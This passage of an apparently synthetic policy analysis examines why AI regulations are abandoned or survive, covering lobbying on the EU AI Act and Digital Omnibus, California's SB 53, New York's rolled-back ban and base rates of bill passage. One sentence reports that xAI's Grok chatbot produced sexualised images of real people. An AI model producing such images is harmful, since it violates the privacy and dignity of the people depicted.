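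Comments may not matter much anyway. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also note that large-scale computer comparisons of comments with final rules have found weak links at best, although other research suggests that businesses have more influence than most. The people who reportedly got Trump's order on pre-release review delayed in May 2026 did so by phoning him, so their influence would not show up in a study of public comments.

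Comparing companies' written requests with official drafts gives more direct evidence of whether lobbying changed a proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) does this for the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards were ready. The Commission proposed postponing the duties by almost a year and a half. DigitalEurope had also asked the Commission to abolish the registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed dropping it for systems in sensitive areas that their own makers judged not to be high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both campaign against corporate lobbying. They attribute a change to the rules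 on automated decisions mainly to insurers rather than technology companies.

However, their comparison lists only requests that match the Commission's text, and a success rate would also require the requests that the Commission turned down. California offers a small example of the fuller count. Of the six Anthropic requests compared with SB 53 earlier, the law met four, partly met another, and left out the one that would have made the quality of a company's safety plan count in court. OpenAI had wanted no state law at all. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, which is odd if he vetoed it because the industry had turned him against regulating AI in general, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) points out.

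Businesses often lose in Brussels too. LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) describes a study of 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. Researchers interviewed Commission officials about 112 disputed points, recorded what 1,043 companies, associations and other groups had wanted, and compared those positions with the resulting laws. The full paper, *When and why does business lose*, reports that outcomes tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what businesses wanted, especially when a proposal was controversial and the European Parliament had strong powers. Businesses were usually defending existing rules that the EU's institutions wanted to change. Two earlier studies had found that the type of group made no difference.

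That finding may explain why the AI Liability Directive was such an easy target. The Commission normally pushes for its own proposals, but it had lost interest in this one, so the industry associations only had to agree with the Commission. The sample includes only proposals that the Commission had already published, so it leaves out any ideas that lobbyists stopped earlier.

The history of the AI Act shows that access alone can achieve little. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, covers the drafts and the lobbying from June 2022 to December 2023. Large American tech companies lobbied intensively in the first half of 2023, and lawmakers responded by making the text stricter. The retreat from that stricter text came in the second half of the year, after the French start-up Mistral AI and the German company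 Aleph Alpha had won over their own governments. Corporate Europe Observatory, which has no wish to play down the power of Google or Microsoft, also thinks the two European companies made the difference.

The compromise left light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for the few above the compute threshold. By narrowing a stricter rule, lobbying helped create one of the rules in the table.

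Across the eight cases, lobbyists did best when one person or institution could give them what they wanted and already favored it. Von der Leyen's second Commission wanted fewer rules, Trump did not want to slow American companies down, and both governors preferred lighter laws. Money and access were not enough to win a majority of senators for the ban on state AI laws.

### Did the language change first?

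The European Commission had come to treat rules like the AI Liability Directive as a burden before it withdrew the proposal.

Licensing and the company promises fit less well. Senators had lost interest in a licensing agency before talk of an AI race took over, and Anthropic wrote its first exception for rivals before governments renamed their safety institutes.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample of official and industry language in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They read 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence and for the arguments used to justify it. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). In the Reuters articles, they found about two tactics per article around the 2023 British summit and the 2024 Seoul summit, and about three around the Paris summit of February 2025,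 when the Commission dropped the directive.

The increase fits a shift towards deregulation, but coding the articles required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their disagreements, the two people reading each article had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

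Framing and lobbying are hard to separate as explanations because lobbying can change how officials frame an issue. Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other tactic, and it consists largely of getting officials to see an issue in a certain way. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, takes its title from the choice that it says technology companies have presented to the EU. It reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence the EU's technology rules. If the Commission got its view of liability rules as a burden from those who would have had to pay under them, then lobbying caused the shift in framing.

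Mario Draghi's report had made a case similar to Meta's about Europe's economy, and Draghi, a former central banker, could tell without Meta that Europe was growing slowly. Meta's arguments and the report probably both contributed to the withdrawal, but the public record doesn't show how much.

Shared assumptions would be even harder to detect. If senators and executives already thought about AI in the same way, nobody would have needed to make a request that could be compared with a bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for such assumptions in 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses to the Senate subcommittee where Altman first proposed licensing.

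### Cheap models and dangerous models

The prediction to test is that unexpectedly cheap models weaken rules based on compute, while unexpectedly dangerous ones make officials want more control.

Cheap models have had little effect so far. DeepSeek's R1 gave critics of compute thresholds a strong example, but no government has abolished a threshold because of it.

Dangerous models had a quicker effect. Mythos led to the order on pre-release review in about two months, and within weeks the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade OpenAI to pause some of its frontier training.

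California is the main counterexample. Signs of danger grew in the year after Newsom's veto, yet SB 53 was weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

So far, surprises have mostly produced measures that a president or a chief executive can take alone. Kingdon's idea of a short policy window would predict this, because an order needs one signature, while a statute needs months of negotiation, during which the alarm may fade. But the Senate talks stalled only a couple of months after the Hugging Face attack, while public concern about AI was still high, so fading attention can't be the whole reason.

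### Elections, overlap and weak legal form

The strongest match in the table is between the 2024 election and the repeal of Biden's order. The election probably ended the export rule too, though chip makers' lobbying makes that case less clear.

In other cases, the same leaders often took a position and later reversed it. Hochul signed New York's ban on unsafe releases and then signed its removal. Von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Liability Directive and the one that withdrew it. Trump's administration first opposed new rules for AI developers and then set up pre-release review.

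Party control does not explain much at the state level either. In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Only about a third of the AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026 had sponsors from both parties, so the parties seem to be reaching some of the same conclusions separately. Lori Trahan's change of plan after the midterms suggests that elections still matter.

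Redundancy partly explains one case. The EU's revised product law made the AI Liability Directive less necessary for the injured pedestrian, though not for the rejected accountant. None of the other proposals ended because another law already served the same purpose.

Weak legal form explains the cases better than either of those explanations. The resolution on robots led to nothing, ministers let their plan for shared danger thresholds lapse, Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature, and Anthropic could rewrite its promise without outside approval. The threshold in the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, survived.

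But New York's ban on unsafe AI releases and Colorado's law on AI discrimination did not survive even after being enacted, because legislators rewrote both laws before their requirements took effect.

Weak form is also hard to separate from weak support. Fifteen MEPs could have removed robot personhood from the resolution by changing sides, and a Parliament that divided would probably not have passed a law on it. The AI Liability Directive and the revised product law come closest to a fair comparison in the record, since the same Commission designed them as a pair in 2022. The product law passed, while the AI Liability Directive never reached a vote. The product law replaced a 1985 directive, so doing nothing would have left Europe with a law written before most software existed. Without the AI Liability Directive, each country kept the fault rules its judges already knew.

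### Most bills fail anyway

These eight proposals are in the table because they are well known and something went wrong with them, so the table can't show how common it is for proposals to be abandoned. Part of the sample in Birhane and colleagues' study has the same problem. Lobbying featured in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3% of the 75 that came from a systematic search. Using only the first group would have made lobbying look more than ten times as common in the news as it did in the second.

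Legislation on any subject also usually fails. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, counted 19,316 bills introduced in the US Congress of 2023 and 2024, of which 636 (3.3%) succeeded. In a later count for 2025 alone, Rogers found that 274 of 11,815 bills (about 2.3%) had succeeded, but because a Congress lasts two years, most of the others could still pass.

State AI bills have passed more often, but the rate depends on what a tracker counts as an AI bill. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) followed 210 bills likely to affect private companies and found that about 9% had passed both chambers or become law. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which uses a broader definition, reports nearly 100 laws from just over 600 bills in 2024, or about 16%. The rate also varies by subject. In Denford and colleagues' data, 38.6% of bills on responsible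 governance passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Many of the responsible governance bills concerned how government uses AI.

Raw counts can mislead in both directions. Washington Monthly points out that bills to name post offices inflate the number of successes, and that some members introduce bills only to be able to announce them. Meanwhile, a bill whose text ends up inside a larger one looks like a failure. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) traced what happened to Senate bills that got beyond committee in 2017 and 2018:

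| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Died in the Senate | 49% |
| Became law on their own | 24% |
| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% |
| Became law as part of another bill | 7% |

The number of bills enacted as part of other bills rose from 36 in that Congress to 102 in the 2021–2022 Congress. Anyone who searched only for the original bill numbers would have recorded all of these bills as failed.

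The right base rate for an AI proposal therefore depends on how far it got. If eight bills each had the ordinary 3.3% chance of success, independently of one another, all eight would fail about 76% of the time (0.967^8). If each had the 31% chance of a Senate bill that got beyond committee, all eight would fail only about 5% of the time (0.69^8). Most of the proposals in the table had some official backing, so the higher rate is the fairer comparison.

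By that standard the proposals' record looks fairly ordinary. Compute thresholds are in force in the EU, three states have passed weaker versions of SB 1047, and the same states require large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul. Three of the eight proposals have therefore at least partly become law, and at a rate of 31% we would expect two or three. Hand-picked proposals from different legal systems can't prove that AI policy is no more fragile than other policy, but they give little reason to think it is unusually fragile.

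Licensing and the pause had little official support, and most such ideas go nowhere, so their failure to become law needs no special explanation. One is needed when a proposal is blocked or weakened after passing the point where most bills die. Governors sign most of the bills that reach them, and legislators seldom remove a law's central prohibition within months of its signing, so California's veto and New York's amendment were both unusual. In both cases, the public record contains the governor's decision but very little about who persuaded the governor.

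## What the surviving rules have in common

New York's ban on unsafe releases lasted about three months after the governor signed it, but California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Political scientists have studied why some reforms outlast others, but mostly in fields far from AI.

### Airlines and tax breaks

The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six major reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argued in *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) that the political struggle continues after enactment because the losers can regroup. He counts airline deregulation among the successes and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 among the failures.

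Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress deregulated the industry and set a date for abolishing the board, so the established airlines lost the agency that had protected them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts that some of these airlines went bankrupt, new ones appeared, and carriers invested in route networks designed for an open market. To restore the old system, Congress would have had to rebuild an agency and fight companies that depended on the open market.

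The 1986 tax law removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, and experts loved it. But Congress kept writing tax bills under the same procedures, and lobbyists had the same reasons to ask for exceptions. George H. W. Bush, vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president, according to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* reports that by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed parts of the reform. Mehrotra and Bayer add that the reform unravelled without being completely overturned.

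Patashnik concluded that reforms last when they change institutions and create groups with a stake in them. On a Niskanen Center podcast in 2021, he said the riskiest policies impose large, immediate losses on a few groups and spread their benefits thinly. Most rules for frontier AI fit this description, because a handful of companies pay for them while everybody else gets a somewhat lower chance of a disaster.

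Young programmes are the most vulnerable. Patashnik cited a study by Berry, Burden and Howell, which found that a US federal programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 8% to 10% of programmes would change or end within two years. Colorado, New York and the EU all changed their main AI laws within about two years of passing them. AI laws may therefore be unusually easy to change once passed, even if they are no harder to pass than other laws. However, three well-known laws are a poor sample, and the study covered spending programmes rather than regulation.

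### How the EU postponed its own law

The AI Act should have been hard to weaken. It binds all 27 member states, the Commission has an AI Office to enforce parts of it, and the Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research showing that later Congresses amend a law more often if many members voted against it, so this large majority should have helped protect the Act.

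Yet the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start. It gives companies until 2 December 2027 to meet the duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products such as toys, it moves the date by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

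The official reason was that the EU was not ready. The Act describes many high-risk duties in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical specifications. If a company follows an approved standard, regulators presume that it complies. Without standards, each company has to work out what the law requires. Governments also had to appoint national authorities and approve the organisations that inspect certain systems. In its November 2025 proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission reported delays in all of this work and warned that they would make compliance much more expensive.

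Companies had been asking for a delay for months. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). Until then most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The Trump administration had also criticised the EU's rules.

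The European letter probably helped, but it did not start the process. The Commission had already said in June that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The executives had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties started on time in August 2025.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. This is unconvincing, because the EU's data-protection bodies soon suggested an alternative. EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported simpler implementation but did not want it to weaken fundamental rights. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, according to AZOP's *Joint Opinion on the European Commission's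 Proposal*. A company doesn't obviously need a finished technical standard to tell people that it is using AI to assess them.

They also objected to a movable deadline. The Commission wanted the duties to start when standards or other support became available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists legal certainty among their concerns. MEPs agreed and made the dates fixed. Companies can now plan, but the duties can't start sooner if the standards arrive early.

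The delay permanently lowers the bar for some systems, although Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the changes would make innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", as quoted in The Stack's *EU kicks AI Act's strictest regs down the road*. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose the developer that rejected the 55-year-old accountant launches a new hiring system in November 2027. Private employers could keep buying and using it for years without the duties ever applying. The AI Act always had an exemption for older systems, but the postponement extended it to products launched during another 16 months.

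### What legislators added

The Digital Omnibus also contains a new prohibition. From 2 December 2026 nobody may sell an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if either of these is true:

- making such material is the system's purpose;
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

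Using any AI system to make such material is also illegal under the Act. The Commission had not proposed the ban. In March 2026, MEPs added it to their position, which they adopted by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

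Legislators also strengthened the AI Office. It gained sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect offices and impose daily penalties. Legislators rejected part of the Commission's deregulation by keeping a registration form, though a shorter one, for systems that their makers judged not to be high-risk, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). But they also moved AI in machinery from most of the Act to the EU's machinery law, and reduced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI.

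### Comparing the designs

A statute takes longer to undo than an executive order. One signature ended Biden's executive order, whereas the Digital Omnibus took eight months, which gave MEPs time to save the registration requirement and add a ban. But a statute is little protection when the people who passed it change their minds, as they did in New York. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) cites research on Congress showing that parties mostly try to repeal their opponents' laws. The retreats in New York and Brussels do not fit that pattern.

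Whether a rule's compute threshold was fixed or adjustable seems to have made little difference to its survival. The EU's adjustable threshold and the fixed ones in California and New York have all survived, while the adjustable one in Biden's order did not. An adjustable threshold may keep a rule useful for longer, but only if officials adjust it, and the European Commission had not adjusted the EU's by the autumn of 2026.

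**An agency with staff and money.** The AI Act allows a rare comparison within one law. The duties for general-purpose models, which an already existing office enforces, went ahead. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which depended on national authorities that some governments had not set up. In the United States, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute to help carry out Biden's order, and the institute outlasted the order under a new name, which fits Peters and Hogwood's findings. But SB 53 has lasted so far without a new regulator. A small office may also survive without achieving much. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks alone, more than its whole model-evaluation unit had in July.

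**The surviving rules use the same text in several places.** A developer that complies with California's law can comply with New York's and Illinois's at little extra cost, so it has less reason to fight each one. Opponents would also have to win in three legislatures, or in Congress, to undo all three. But matching texts can also spread weaker rules, as when New York cut its law back towards California's. In the EU, a single amendment postponed the high-risk duties in all 27 countries.

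**The surviving rules impose duties that companies already largely meet.** Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The high-risk duties, by contrast, were new to thousands of hospitals, employers and software firms, many of them European, and their governments listened to their objections. New York's ban is a partial exception, because it disappeared even though Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to hold back dangerous models when legislators passed it. Companies may accept a duty that they can interpret themselves but oppose the same duty when a court can enforce it.

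The surviving rules have people who will defend them. State attorneys general defended the laws that the proposed federal ban threatened. The nudification ban had obvious beneficiaries, including women and children whose pictures strangers had altered. The accountant, by contrast, may never learn that an AI system rejected her, so she is unlikely to lobby for better training data. Illinois's audit requirement may create a different kind of supporter in 2028, when it starts to give auditors steady business, much as deregulation gave business to new airlines.

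| Rule | Legal form | Was an enforcer ready? | Did companies already do most of it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | Yes | The largest developers did | In force |
| EU high-risk duties | Statute | Not in every country | No | Postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | Yes | The largest developers did | In force |
| New York's ban on unsafe releases | Statute | Yes | Some had promised to | Removed |
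| Reports under Biden's order | Executive order | Yes | Partly | Revoked |

The two rules in the table that remain fully in force are both statutes with an enforcer and mostly familiar duties. There are too few rules to tell which of these features mattered most. The EU's general-purpose duties, for instance, may have gone ahead because the AI Office was ready, or because they affected far fewer companies than the high-risk duties.

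Timing is another difference. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that delayed benefits make a policy fragile. America's Social Security programme began collecting payroll tax in 1937 and was due to start paying pensions in 1942, but Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 to strengthen support for the programme. The EU gave companies two years to prepare for the high-risk duties, and during that time companies spent money but the duties made nobody safer. The nudification ban, by contrast, took effect about four months after it became law.

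### Are the surviving rules simply the weak ones?

These rules may last because they demand little. A company has no reason to fight a law that requires it to publish a document it has already written. Patashnik and Zelizer warn that Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without making real changes. A law can also survive while later measures destroy its purpose, which Patashnik calls "smothering". Ending a programme can even be the right decision, as when Congress closed the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression-era jobs programme, because the Second World War had given young people other work.

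The objection is largely right about SB 53, which allows a company with a weak safety plan to release a dangerous model. Durability alone is therefore a poor measure of success. A better measure is how much a rule changes what companies do, and by that measure SB 53 has achieved a little. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop. The law did not prevent this, but Anthropic's legal duties remained.

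Legislators can also strengthen a weak rule later. Congress made Social Security much more generous in 1939 and 1950, and Illinois has already added audits to California's model. But pensioners who received money every month helped Social Security expand, and no group gets such a tangible benefit from a safety framework.

The nudification ban is the best evidence that a strict rule can pass. It prohibits a product outright, and legislators adopted it in the same law that gave other companies more time to comply. It is also narrow, and most businesses lose nothing by it. By 5 December it had applied for only three days, too short to know whether anyone would enforce it.
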